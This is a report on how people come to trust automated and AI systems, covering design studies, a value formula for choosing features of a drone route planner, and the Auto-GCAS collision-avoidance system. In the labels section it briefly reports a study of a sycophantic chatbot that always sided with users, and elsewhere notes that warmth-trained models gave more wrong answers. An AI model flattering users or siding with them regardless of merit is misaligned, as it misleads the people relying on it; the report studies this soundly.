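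According to the model, human-like design improves calibration only if it helps people predict failures. A face might raise expectations at first, but the effect should fade as users see how the system performs.

In the experiment, 98 students looked through a simulated submarine periscope and identified the class and heading of 96 ships. An aid called SAM gave them advice, which was right for every ship in clear weather, half in haze and none in fog. SAM appeared as a humanoid robot to some students and as a camera lens to others. It spoke in a monotone, in a voice that rose and fell at random, or in a voice that fell on correct information and rose on whichever part was wrong. Carter and colleagues analysed the results of 93 students.

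They measured calibration with d′ ("d-prime"), which shows how well people separate right advice from wrong:

d′ = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. Someone who accepts right and wrong advice equally often scores 0. Someone who accepts 85% of right advice and 15% of wrong advice scores about 2.1, and someone who accepts 99% of right advice and 1% of wrong advice scores about 4.7.

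| | Monotone | Random inflection | Meaningful inflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated human-likeness | 0.93 | 1.65 | 2.02 |
| Trust questionnaire | 4.55 | 4.90 | 5.39 |
| Calibration (d′) | 2.06 | 2.16 | 4.54 |
| Confidence in accepted advice, from 1 to 7 | 4.99 | 4.97 | 5.79 |

Random inflection made SAM seem more human but did not improve calibration, which is good evidence for the model. SAM's appearance made no difference either, as average trust was 4.93 with both pictures.

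The result for appearance is weaker than the result for voice because students rated the robot no more human-like than the lens. In a follow-up, 17 people who saw both pictures found the robot much more human-like, so the students may have missed the difference because they had no comparison.

In the voice experiment, the meaningful inflection marked every error and gave no false warnings, and the researchers had trained that group to recognise it. A red light beside each wrong answer might have worked just as well, but no group had one. The experiment therefore shows that a perfect error signal helps people, but doesn't establish whether voice is the best way to deliver it. A real planner can only estimate when it is wrong, so its voice would help less.

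In Carter and colleagues' study, d′ rose between the first and last blocks of ships by 0.69 in the meaningful-voice group and by 0.50 in the monotone group, and their analysis favoured a model in which improvement did not differ between groups. These results cast doubt on their further claim that calibration improved with practice only in the meaningful-voice group.

### Human-likeness without information

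A much larger experiment also found that human-like design had no overall effect on trust (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025, *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*). In it, 2,400 people in six countries chatted with an AI about everyday topics such as food. The least human-like version had a robot icon and gave quick, factual replies. The most human-like version had a name and an informal tone, varied its response times and asked friendly follow-up questions.

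People found the friendlier version more human-like and engaged with it more (d = 0.25). But in a game where they could entrust up to 100 points to the AI, they entrusted almost exactly the same amount to each version (d = 0.002). The sample was large enough to rule out a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. Participants didn't see the friendlier version as more competent, which may be why they didn't trust it more. The result may not hold for medical advice or for a system that speaks aloud.

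Warmth may still affect whether people accept a particular answer. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six hard factual questions and a chatbot that was right on three of them. The warm version gave the same answers as the neutral one but added "Amazing question!", emojis and an offer to explore the topic. Participants could search the web.

The warm style roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with a wrong answer (a factor of 2.05, p = 0.03). It raised the odds of agreeing with a right answer by almost as much (a factor of 1.93), but Yazan and colleagues emphasise the result for wrong answers because the other fell just short of significance (p = 0.057). Warmth therefore seems to have made people more likely to agree whether the answer was right or wrong. The evidence is fairly weak, since the effect across all answers was smaller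 and not significant, and people given wrong answers did not score measurably worse with the warm chatbot.

Yazan and colleagues kept the facts constant by rewriting finished answers, but training a model to be warmer may also change the facts in its answers. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, trained five models to be warmer and found error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher. The problem did not show up on standard benchmarks, so developers who change a model's manner need to retest it on the questions their users ask.

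### Rank and manners

Gall and Stanton (2024), in *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less*, tested whether people treat a machine's rank as they would a person's. Thirty-one participants guided aircraft past a danger zone with help from six AI teammates. Three looked like men in army shirts and greeted participants aloud, and the other three looked like machines and stayed silent. The teammates in each group had one, two and three stars to show their rank, and participants had two. All six teammates made errors at the same rate. Gall and Stanton counted accepting a recommendation as trust, and rejecting it, ignoring it or switching to manual control as a lack of trust.

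Participants were more likely to accept recommendations from one-star agents than from three-star ones (odds ratio 1.56), and less likely to accept them from machine-like agents than from human-like ones (odds ratio 0.68). If people accepted 31% of recommendations from a three-star, human-like agent, these ratios would mean they accepted about 41% from a one-star, human-like agent and 23% from a three-star, machine-like one. On hard missions, participants blamed one-star, human-like agents 0.73 points less on a seven-point scale than one-star, machine-like agents, and 0.92 points less than three-star, human-like agents.

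The stars may not explain these differences. When Gall and Stanton asked whether each agent seemed a leader or a follower, participants rated all six about the same, though a few mentioned rank in their comments ("Expected more from 3-star agents"). The analysis also appears to treat 8,195 decisions from only 31 people as independent, which would make the results look more certain than they are.

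Even if the effects are real, they are not clearly desirable. The agents were equally reliable, so participants had no good reason to accept more advice from some than from others. Gall and Stanton also don't report acceptance of right and wrong recommendations separately. Blaming the system less could also be a problem if operators who blame themselves for its errors don't report them.

In the best-known experiment on politeness in automation, politeness was mostly a matter of timing rather than a surface cue. Parasuraman and Miller (2004), in *Trust and Etiquette in High-Criticality Automated Systems*, had 16 people use a flight simulator with an aid for diagnosing engine faults. The polite aid gave a five-second warning before its advice and stayed silent if the user was already doing what it recommended. The rude aid interrupted without warning and pushed the next step before the user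 had finished the current one.

Good manners in an automated aid raised both users' trust and the share of faults they diagnosed correctly. People did almost as well with a polite aid that was right 60% of the time as with a rude one that was right 80% of the time. With 16 participants, this can't establish that manners make up for 20 percentage points of reliability, but it suggests that people can fail to benefit from good advice when it is badly timed. Because the polite aid improved diagnosis, the extra trust in it was at least partly justified.

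### Labels

Calling a system "trustworthy" seems to have very little effect. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, Dorsch and Deroy (2025) had 478 people read a description of either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI". Participants then read three stories, each using the same label, about cars that helped with planning, parking and steering, and answered eight questions about whether they would accept such technology.

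The label made no significant difference to how accountable people held the AI (3.47 out of 5 for "trustworthy", 3.53 for "reliable"), how much they blamed it (3.50 and 3.52) or how confident they would feel driving with it (3.42 and 3.50). It affected answers to only two of the eight acceptance questions. People who read "trustworthy" agreed more that the technology would be easy to learn and that it cares about people's well-being. The label did not change perceived competence or intention to use the technology.

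The first of these effects could easily be chance (p = 0.048), since eight independent tests have about a one-in-three chance of producing at least one such result when there is no real effect. The evidence for the second is stronger (p = 0.003), but that group had read a description saying that trustworthy AI should care about ethical norms, so they may have been repeating it. The experiment also had no unlabelled group, so it can't show whether either word is better than no label.

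Certificates from outside bodies might do more to raise trust, but the evidence is mixed. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) cites two earlier studies in which labels had no effect on trust. It also cites a proposed "tipping point", below which labels raise trust and above which they add nothing. If that is right, labels have the most effect on trust in the least trustworthy systems.

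Warning labels can lower trust in a chatbot without reliably reducing its influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong reduced their trust in its morals (d = −0.18) and its performance (d = −0.11). It did not reliably reduce their belief that they had been in the right (d = −0.08, 95% interval −0.19 to +0.03). The banner may still have a small benefit, but a company that judged it by trust ratings would overestimate that benefit.

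### Why the results conflict

These mostly weak results seem to contradict two meta-analyses cited in *Talking body*, which found that human-like design clearly raised trust. One covered 78 robot studies with about 6,000 participants, and the other covered 108 samples with about 11,000. A separate meta-analysis by Li and colleagues, which compared responses to an AI with responses to a person, linked human-like design to lower acceptance of the AI.

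Part of the conflict comes from confusing a design with people's impression of it, a problem that also affects Yu's pooled correlations. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026), human-like cues made an AI seem more human but did not directly change trust, although people who saw the AI as more human trusted it more.

The task matters because it determines what other evidence people have. Carter and colleagues' students learned the right answer after every ship, so they soon didn't need any information from SAM's face. Someone chatting about food has no such record of right answers, and the manner of the conversation is a large part of the product. The kind of cue matters too. Abramson and colleagues describe a study in which warmth produced more trust than competence in human-like chatbots, while competence produced more in machine-like ones.

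A human form also raises expectations, which can increase or reduce trust. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that human-like design increased stated trust in Brazil, while one version of it reduced trust in Japan, where they suspect it seemed inauthentic. These differences are tentative because each version was tested on only about 100 people per country. Gall and Stanton describe an earlier experiment in which people trusted human-like agents less at first but lost less trust when the agents performed badly. Whether human-likeness appeared harmful or helpful therefore depended on whether trust was measured at the start or after errors.

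Finally, researchers measure different outcomes. In Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' first study, which measured liking, about 76% of people said they would prefer a more human-like AI, but the trust game in their second study showed no gain in trust. Carter and colleagues describe an investment game in which players similarly preferred realistic faces but entrusted no more money to them. Across the research they review, effects are usually small and appear more often in what people say than in what they do.

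### Two planners with the same voice

The best argument for human-like design is that people already know how to use speech and gesture. An operator watching a video feed can hear doubt in a voice without looking away. Carter and colleagues describe a semi-automated car that showed a shrugging cartoon figure when it was uncertain, which helped drivers respond faster and rely on the car more appropriately. A pleasant voice might also persuade people to try a good system they would otherwise ignore, such as the automatic landing that some Army drone operators refuse to use.

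The argument against a pleasant voice is that it also makes bad advice more persuasive. *Talking body* cites an experiment in which a "smiling" voice raised trust and kept it high despite evidence that the speaker was untrustworthy.

Suppose that two route planners have identical voices, but one is right 95% of the time and the other 60%. When the routes appear as text, operators accept two-thirds of the right ones and one-third of the wrong ones from either planner. If the voice doubles the odds of acceptance, roughly as warmth did in Yazan and colleagues' experiment, operators will accept 80% of the right routes and 50% of the wrong ones.

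| | Planner right 95% of the time | Planner right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Right routes accepted, text → voice | 380 → 456 | 240 → 288 |
| Wrong routes accepted, text → voice | 10 → 15 | 80 → 120 |
| Extra right routes for each extra wrong one | 15.2 | 1.2 |

If rejecting a good route wastes $5 of the operator's time and flying a bad one causes a $20 delay, the persuasive voice saves $280 with the better planner and loses $560 with the worse one. If a bad route destroys a $5,000 drone, the voice loses money with both planners, even though the better one is right 95% of the time.

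The argument that a human-like voice gets people to try a system is stronger, provided the trial is safe. Over 20 simulated routes, the better planner would make about one mistake and the worse one about eight, so operators who saw the results could soon tell which was better. The voice would no longer be needed by then, and keeping it is riskier if people are slower to lose trust in human-like systems.

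A voice would help operators with both planners if it conveyed accurate information. For example, if it rose whenever a route was doubtful, operators would hear it rise far more often with the 60% planner. This requires a confidence estimate that separates good routes from bad ones. Without one, a neutral voice is safer than a confident one. Developers can check what their users are responding to by giving the same voice to a deliberately worse version of the planner in a simulator. If users accept its bad routes about as often as its good ones, the voice is not helping them choose.

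## Setting development priorities from the evidence

A company with a drone route planner and a long list of possible features has to decide what to build first. The simplest method is to build the features in order of how much they raise trust. Researchers have already published rankings of features by trust, so the company wouldn't need to run its own studies.

The method gives the right order only if four premises are true, none of which is safe to assume: more trust is better, the effects in the studies carry over to this planner, the amount of trust a feature adds doesn't depend on what else is in the product, and all the features cost about the same.

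### Four doubtful premises

In private flying, more trust in automation can be dangerous. Walsh (2026), in *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents*, reports a warning from the General Aviation Joint Safety Committee that relying too much on the autopilot and losing practice at flying by hand can both contribute to fatal "controlled flight into terrain" crashes. In these crashes, a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. A feature that made these pilots trust the autopilot more could therefore cause deaths. Fighter pilots, however, have a system that prevents the same kind of crash, but only if they trust it enough to leave it on.

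The second premise, that effects carry over, is weak for newer systems. Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021), in *Trusted Partners*, point out that much of the research on trust covers automation and older expert systems, with notably less on AI. Researchers have studied many AI agents since then, but few of these studies involved drones or professional operators. Users also differ in how much they already trust AI. Konaev and colleagues cite a survey of 18,000 adults in which 70% of respondents in China said they trusted AI, compared with 25% in the United States. A feature that raises trust among sceptics in the United States may therefore have little effect in China.

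Small details of a feature can also matter more than the feature itself. Lyons, Clark and colleagues (2017), in *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems*, describe an experiment in which a robot made mistakes while guiding people through a virtual building. In an emergency that followed, people had to decide whether to follow the robot to an exit. When the robot apologised or explained itself straight after its mistakes, trust did not recover. The same words restored trust completely when the robot said them just before the decision. A ranking with a single entry for "apologies" would average the two results and hide the effect of timing.

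The value of a feature also depends on the system's other features. In the experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, a more detailed display helped most when the decision aid was unreliable. Features also differ in how long they take to build, since a new voice might take a week to add and a better wind model a year.

### Good systems that people leave off

Supporters of the method can reply that useful systems often go unused, and that a system's other qualities don't matter until someone switches it on. For example, the Army operators who refuse to use their drone's automatic landing get no benefit from its reliability. Lyons, Clark and colleagues treat underreliance as a threat to the armed forces in its own right, because it wastes money and effort.

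If a system clearly performs better than its users and they rarely turn it on, their distrust is the main obstacle, and it makes sense to work on that first. But developers need evidence about the system's performance, not just about trust, to know that it is better. They should also measure use directly, since a feature can raise trust ratings while the system stays switched off.

### Counting what users accept

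A better method is to estimate how much good and harm come from the outputs that users accept:

value = (right outputs accepted × benefit) − (wrong outputs accepted × harm)

Benefit and harm are measured relative to rejecting the output, which counts as zero. Suppose an operator who rejects a route draws her own. If accepting a correct route saves her four minutes and accepting a wrong one adds 40 minutes of work, then the benefit is 1 and the harm is 10, in units of four minutes.

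An invented planner produces 1,000 routes, 900 of them right. Operators accept 80% of the right routes and 60% of the wrong ones, so the planner's value is 720 − (60 × 10), or 120. Its developers can raise accuracy to 95%, add a confidence display that separates right routes from wrong ones fairly well, or add a human voice that makes operators more likely to accept any route. The table shows the results, with the gain over the present planner in brackets.

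| | Right routes accepted | Wrong routes accepted | Value if harm is 10 | Value if harm is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present planner | 720 of 900 (80%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 120 | 660 |
| Higher accuracy | 760 of 950 (80%) | 30 of 50 (60%) | 460 (+340) | 730 (+70) |
| Confidence display | 765 of 900 (85%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 365 (+245) | 725 (+65) |
| Human voice | 810 of 900 (90%) | 70 of 100 (70%) | 110 (−10) | 740 (+80) |

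If the company judged trust by how many routes operators accept, it would build the voice first (880 accepted), then the display (805), and leave accuracy until last (790). This is exactly the wrong order when a wrong route does ten times as much harm as a right one does good. The voice makes the planner slightly worse than it was. If a voice persuaded operators to accept every route, the planner's value would fall to −100, and the company would do better to withdraw the planner.

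With harm at 1, the voice moves from last place to first. It adds 90 right routes and 10 wrong ones, which is worthwhile if a wrong route does no more harm than a right one does good. That is very unlikely to be true of drones, though it might be true of a program that suggests titles for holiday photos.

Developers rarely know the harm precisely, but they may not need to. In this example, higher accuracy is better than the voice whenever harm is above 1.25. A team that is sure the harm from a bad route is at least twice the benefit of a good one can therefore put the voice last, even if it doesn't know whether the true figure is 5 or 50.

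How users will respond to an improvement is harder to predict. The table's figures hold only if operators still accept 60% of wrong routes after accuracy rises, but people tend to check a reliable system less. If they start accepting 80%, the gain from higher accuracy falls from 340 to 240, just below the gain from the display. The two gains are equal at 79%. Even if operators accepted every wrong route and still rejected a fifth of the right ones, higher accuracy would be worth having, since the planner's value would be 260. But it would no longer be the obvious thing to build first.

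By the same formula, raising trust can be worth more than raising accuracy when few operators use a planner that already adds value. Suppose only one operator in ten uses the planner and the rest draw their routes by hand. Its value per 1,000 routes is then 12, and higher accuracy would add only 34. Persuading more operators to use the same planner, until half of them did, would add 48. But if the planner were right only 85% of the time, with the same acceptance rates, its value would be −220 if every operator used it, and each new user would add to the loss. A company should therefore find out whether the value is positive before it promotes the product.

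One objection to this method is that it allows time savings to offset injuries. A feature could score well even if it occasionally caused a drone to crash into a crowd, provided it saved enough operators enough time, and the people injured would not be the ones who benefited. For harms like this, a company needs a fixed limit that applies however convenient a feature is, and it should use the formula only to choose among features that stay within that limit. It should also calculate separately for tasks with very different stakes, since an average across empty fields and city centres would not be accurate for either.

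### Cost and dependencies

Suppose improving accuracy would take 20 weeks of work and adding the confidence display would take five. With harm set at 10, the accuracy work gains 17 units of value per week of work and the display gains 49, so developers should build the display first.

That is true only if the planner already has a confidence score that is higher for right routes than for wrong ones. If building and checking that score takes another ten weeks, the display gains about 16 per week and ranks just behind accuracy. Developers would need a record of which past routes were right to build the score. They would probably need the same record to improve accuracy, so they should not count all the time spent collecting it against the display. They may therefore need to collect that record first, although users would not see it or trust the planner more because of it.

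A feature's value can also depend on the order of work. Adding the voice to the present planner loses 10 units, but adding it after raising accuracy to 95% gains 45, because operators then have fewer wrong routes to accept. The display becomes less valuable after the accuracy work, for a similar reason. The display and the accuracy work together would gain about 488 units, assuming the display has the same effect on acceptance as before, which is less than the 585 implied by the table. Developers should therefore redo the calculation after each release instead of following a list made at the start.

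The US Air Force faced a dependency of this kind with its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), which takes control of a fighter jet that is about to hit the ground. According to NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, the system worked on a prototype F-16 in the 1980s, but data storage was not yet good enough to put it on operational aircraft. The Air Force began installing it nearly 30 years after engineers had developed it, a delay that better trust ratings would not have shortened.

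NLR adds that the prospect of saving money by reducing accidents finally persuaded the Pentagon. Air Combat Command, which supplies the US Air Force's combat aircraft, describes an estimate that each dollar spent on the system would preserve $65 worth of aircraft. The estimate was a forecast, and it left out the value of the pilots' lives, so the true return could be much larger.

### Finding out what users need

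The formula compares features already on the list. Developers can start the list from users' accounts of their work or from an analysis of what the system has to do.

McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues (2018) take the first approach in *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide*, written mainly at MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government. Developers rarely used the published research on teaming, so the guide turns it into general requirements under ten themes. These include observability (users can see what the system is doing), directability (users can redirect it), directing attention and calibrated trust. One instruction to designers is to aim for "appropriate trust rather than greater trust", which contradicts the first premise of the simple method.

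A development team using the guide interviews at least three to five experienced people in each role, for about 90 minutes each. The team asks more about incidents than opinions, such as times when the system confused interviewees or when they missed something important. It then sorts the answers by theme and uses them to make the general requirements specific. For example, one general requirement is that operators can redirect the automation's tasks. For a telescope that runs itself, this became a requirement that the operator can step in if the telescope starts to close its dome.

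The requirements under the theme of calibrated trust include keeping false alarms low, revealing the assumptions behind a calculation and showing when the system last updated its information. Another requirement is to tell users where they can rely on the system, where they need to watch it more closely and where its performance is unacceptable. McDermott and colleagues give the example of a targeting system that tells its user it is 99% accurate over land but misses 22% of targets over water.

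The guide is less help in deciding what to build first. Teams short of time can choose the themes that came up most often in the interviews, or those they expect to affect performance most. Counting mentions is risky because people can describe only the problems they noticed. An operator who accepted a bad route and never found out can't mention it. Overreliance will therefore tend to come up less often than false alarms, which annoy people every day. Expected effect on performance is the better test, and the value formula is one way to estimate it.

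Some of the requirements also conflict. One is that designers should consider giving the automation final authority over some time-critical decisions, and another is that the automation must always remain subordinate to the operator. McDermott and colleagues acknowledge such conflicts and explain that no single system needs to meet every requirement. According to its summary, the guide draws on a literature search from 2016 and 2017, so it predates AI agents built on language models.

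The guide includes a review for existing systems, which can reveal problems that no ranking would contain. McDermott and colleagues tried it on a prototype for controlling several unmanned vehicles. When a vehicle's sensor failed, the vehicle continued its task until the operator noticed. The software also started some tasks on its own without showing why, so operators had to investigate. A developer could fix both problems without knowing how "transparency" ranks against "reliability" in general.

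*Using a Functional Architecture to Identify Human-Automation Trust Needs and Design Requirements* (Johnson, 2016) starts from the system's functions instead. Johnson imagined a drone that identifies ships on the open ocean without a continuous radio link to its operators. The thesis breaks the drone's mission into functions such as searching, detecting and tracking. Johnson then sorts the smaller steps into those that involve no reasoning, such as reading a database, solving an equation or taking a sensor reading, and those that do, such as finding the best search path or matching an image to a type of ship. For each group, Johnson works out what people need to know about its purpose, process and performance, Lee and See's three grounds for trust, and derives design requirements from those needs.

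A developer applying this method to the route planner might separate looking up the wind from choosing a drone. Looking up the wind involves no reasoning, so the operator mainly needs to know how old the data is and whether the sensor works. Choosing a drone involves weighing speed against battery charge, so she also needs to know what the planner weighed.

Johnson recommends doing this analysis before the detailed design, when changes are still easy to make. It can also rule features out early. Operators who have no link to a drone can't approve its actions or stop it mid-mission, so the developers of Johnson's drone could drop approval prompts and stop buttons for that part of the flight, even if users say they like them. They would have to rely on what operators can do beforehand, such as setting limits, and on a good record to read afterwards. However, the method shows only what people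 should need according to a theory. Johnson's drone was hypothetical, so no operator could confirm that the requirements were right.

### Ordered rules in a fighter jet

Auto-GCAS shows how development priorities can shape a finished product. The software predicts the jet's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it takes control, rolls the wings level, pulls up hard and then returns control to the pilot. Engineers built it for pilots who have passed out from high acceleration or lost track of which way is up. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) explains that earlier systems mostly gave warnings, which are no use to an unconscious pilot.

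The designers followed three rules in strict order:

1. Do no harm to the pilot or the aircraft.
2. Do not impede the mission.
3. Avoid collisions with the ground.

The system's purpose, preventing ground collisions, comes last among its rules. FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a page about open-source versions of the software, explains why. If a system keeps interfering with normal flying, pilots turn it off and it protects nobody. Needless manoeuvres could also distract or disorient a pilot who was fine before. The first rule means the software does nothing when its data may be wrong. It disables itself, for example, if it can't verify which way up the aircraft is, since a recovery based on bad data could fly the jet into the ground.

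A hypothetical example shows how the second rule can save lives overall. Suppose a version of the system that intervenes early would prevent 98 of every 100 crashes while it is on, but it interrupts so often that pilots leave it on for only 60% of flights. If every flight is equally dangerous, it prevents about 59 of every 100 crashes. A version that waits longer before intervening might prevent only 90 of every 100 while it is on, but if pilots leave it on for 95% of flights, it prevents about 86 overall.

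To apply the second rule, the engineers needed to know when pilots would consider a takeover a nuisance. Pilots flew towards terrain in different conditions, pulled up when they reached their own limit of comfort, and then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. The engineers used the results to define a "nuisance budget", which is the time the software has to act after a takeover stops being a nuisance and before even a maximum-effort pull-up would fail to clear the ground. Earlier projects had measured nuisance by height above the ground, which is a poor guide because a jet in a steep dive has much less time than one in level flight at the same height.

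The budget also avoids a problem with strictly ordered rules. Taken literally, the second rule would forbid the engineers to accept even one more nuisance, even if doing so would prevent many more crashes. By setting a threshold for what pilots will tolerate, the engineers could satisfy the second rule and then use all the remaining time for the third.

Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 experimental test pilots who had used the system. Its avoidance of false alarms did most for their trust, followed by its reliability in testing. They also valued the design of the pilot's display, where a pair of arrows move together as the ground gets dangerously close, so the takeover doesn't surprise the pilot. Another design choice they valued was a manoeuvre that matches the one pilots learn in training.

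This is useful evidence because the pilots were experts who had risked their lives with a real system. But the interviews produced themes rather than measured effects, so we can't tell from them how much more false alarms mattered than reliability. The pilots had also worked with a programme whose second rule was to avoid nuisances, which may have influenced what they thought was important. The system was also very reliable by then. Air Combat Command reports that it made 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 test flights without a failure. Pilots would surely have talked about reliability first if the system had failed one time in ten.

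Pilots can also trust Auto-GCAS too much. Its designers aimed to prevent up to 98% of the kinds of crash that had happened in the past, so pilots who believe it will always save them are wrong. Lyons and colleagues worry that such pilots might fly more aggressively, and that some could use the arrows to judge how low they can go. A feature that helps pilots anticipate the system could therefore encourage them to fly in ways that make them more likely to need it. Lyons and colleagues call for more research on this, and an interview study with test pilots is unlikely to settle it.

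Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft in service. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop it, gives 13 pilots and 12 aircraft in *Auto GCAS*. Israel will soon install the system on its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The rescue counts establish that the system works when it is on, but not that pilots leave it on because of the order of its rules, since nobody has fielded a version with a different order. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, found that F-16 pilots generally received the system well in their first year with it, though some factors lowered their trust.

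Other developers can copy the method of asking what would make users switch the system off and turning the answer into a number that engineers can test. They should check that the rules suit their own system before copying them. Doing nothing when unsure is a sensible default in a jet, since the pilot is usually awake and flying well. A delivery drone with no pilot has nobody to fall back on, so its developers would need a safe action for doubtful cases, such as landing in an empty field.

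### Choosing and testing the next feature

A development team can begin by finding out what kind of mistake its users make. It needs a sample of past outputs that experts have marked as right or wrong, and a record of which ones users accepted. The table lists some patterns the team might find and features that would be reasonable to try.

| What the team finds | What is probably wrong | Features to try |
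|---|---|---|
| Operators leave the planner off, though its routes are better than theirs | Underreliance | Fewer false alarms; a safe trial with visible results; a way to adjust routes |
| They accept right and wrong routes about equally often | They can't tell which routes are bad | Confidence for each route; marks on old or missing data; evidence from outside the planner |
| They doubt the right routes but accept them anyway | They have no time to check, or nothing better to do | Fewer prompts; quicker checks; a way to postpone a flight |
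| They reject bad routes but their own are just as bad | Nobody has the information needed | Better data or accuracy; a second source |
| They notice the problem after launch | They can't act in time | Earlier warnings; a safe way to interrupt |

In the third row, "the right routes" to doubt are the bad ones. A busy operator may already know which routes are bad, in which case a better confidence display would help her little. If the log doesn't show why operators accepted a route, the team should ask them.

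The team can then pick two or three candidates and use the formula, with rough guesses, to drop any that wouldn't be worth building even if they worked. The guesses will often be wrong, so the team also needs to test the remaining candidates with real users and plant errors in some of the outputs.

Errors in a test should resemble the ones that happen in use. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes how US Army researchers did this while studying 114 soldiers at six events with armed drones and four-legged robots. They recorded the difficulties and errors of people and machines in a tabletop war game and in field exercises. They then built these into a simulation with the same kind of terrain and equipment, and tested 26 soldiers in it. At a later event, three groups of soldiers each used a drone. The drones differed in how well they worked,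 and all three eventually broke.

Mezzacappa and colleagues report no comparison of how much each group relied on its drone, so their work is more useful as a model for designing a test than as a source of results. They wrote a trust questionnaire especially for soldiers, but after analysing which answers went together, they concluded that it might not measure trust clearly. Some questions were confusing or covered two things at once. A company that writes its own trust survey quickly is unlikely to do better, which is another reason to count what people accept and reject.

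The test should include some planted errors that the new feature can't detect. If a confidence display is supposed to flag old wind data, the test should include routes with old data and routes where the data is new but wrong. Otherwise, the display will look better than it is, and the team won't find out whether operators stop checking the routes it fails to flag.

When sizing a test, the number of errors matters more than the number of outputs. If a new version of a route planner reduces the share of wrong routes that operators accept from 60% to 40%, a team needs roughly 100 wrong routes per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, and more if the same few operators judge them all. If the planner gets one route in 100 wrong, that takes 10,000 routes per version. Planting errors so that one route in 20 is wrong cuts this to 2,000. But operators who see five times as many errors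 as usual will probably check more carefully than they do at work, so the test may make both versions look safer than they are.

Developers should also test under varied conditions. In their article on certifiable trust, Lyons and colleagues recommend that users train with both good and poor communication links, and in situations where the system performs badly. They also cite a meta-analysis in which failures reduced performance most when the automation had been carrying out actions itself. A test of a planner that launches drones on its own should therefore include a shift in which the planner stops working halfway through.

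For each version, the team should record the share of right routes accepted, the share of wrong routes accepted, and the gap between them, which measures selective reliance. It should also measure workload by timing decisions and checking whether performance on other tasks drops. Suppose the confidence display adds 20 seconds to each decision. Over 1,000 routes, that adds about five and a half hours, the time saved by accepting 83 right routes at four minutes each. Subtracting those 83 routes reduces the display's gain from 245 to 162 if harm is 10, and turns a gain of 65 into a loss of 18 if harm is 1.

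After release, the ordinary usage log will record which routes operators accepted, but not whether they should have accepted them. The team therefore needs experts to check a random sample of routes, including rejected ones, and it can continue to plant errors in simulator sessions. It should repeat these checks after every update and whenever conditions change, such as when winter starts or a new group of operators joins, and especially when accuracy improves. If operators of the invented planner accepted 60% of wrong routes before an improvement in accuracy and 85% six months later, the team should move the confidence display to the top of its list.
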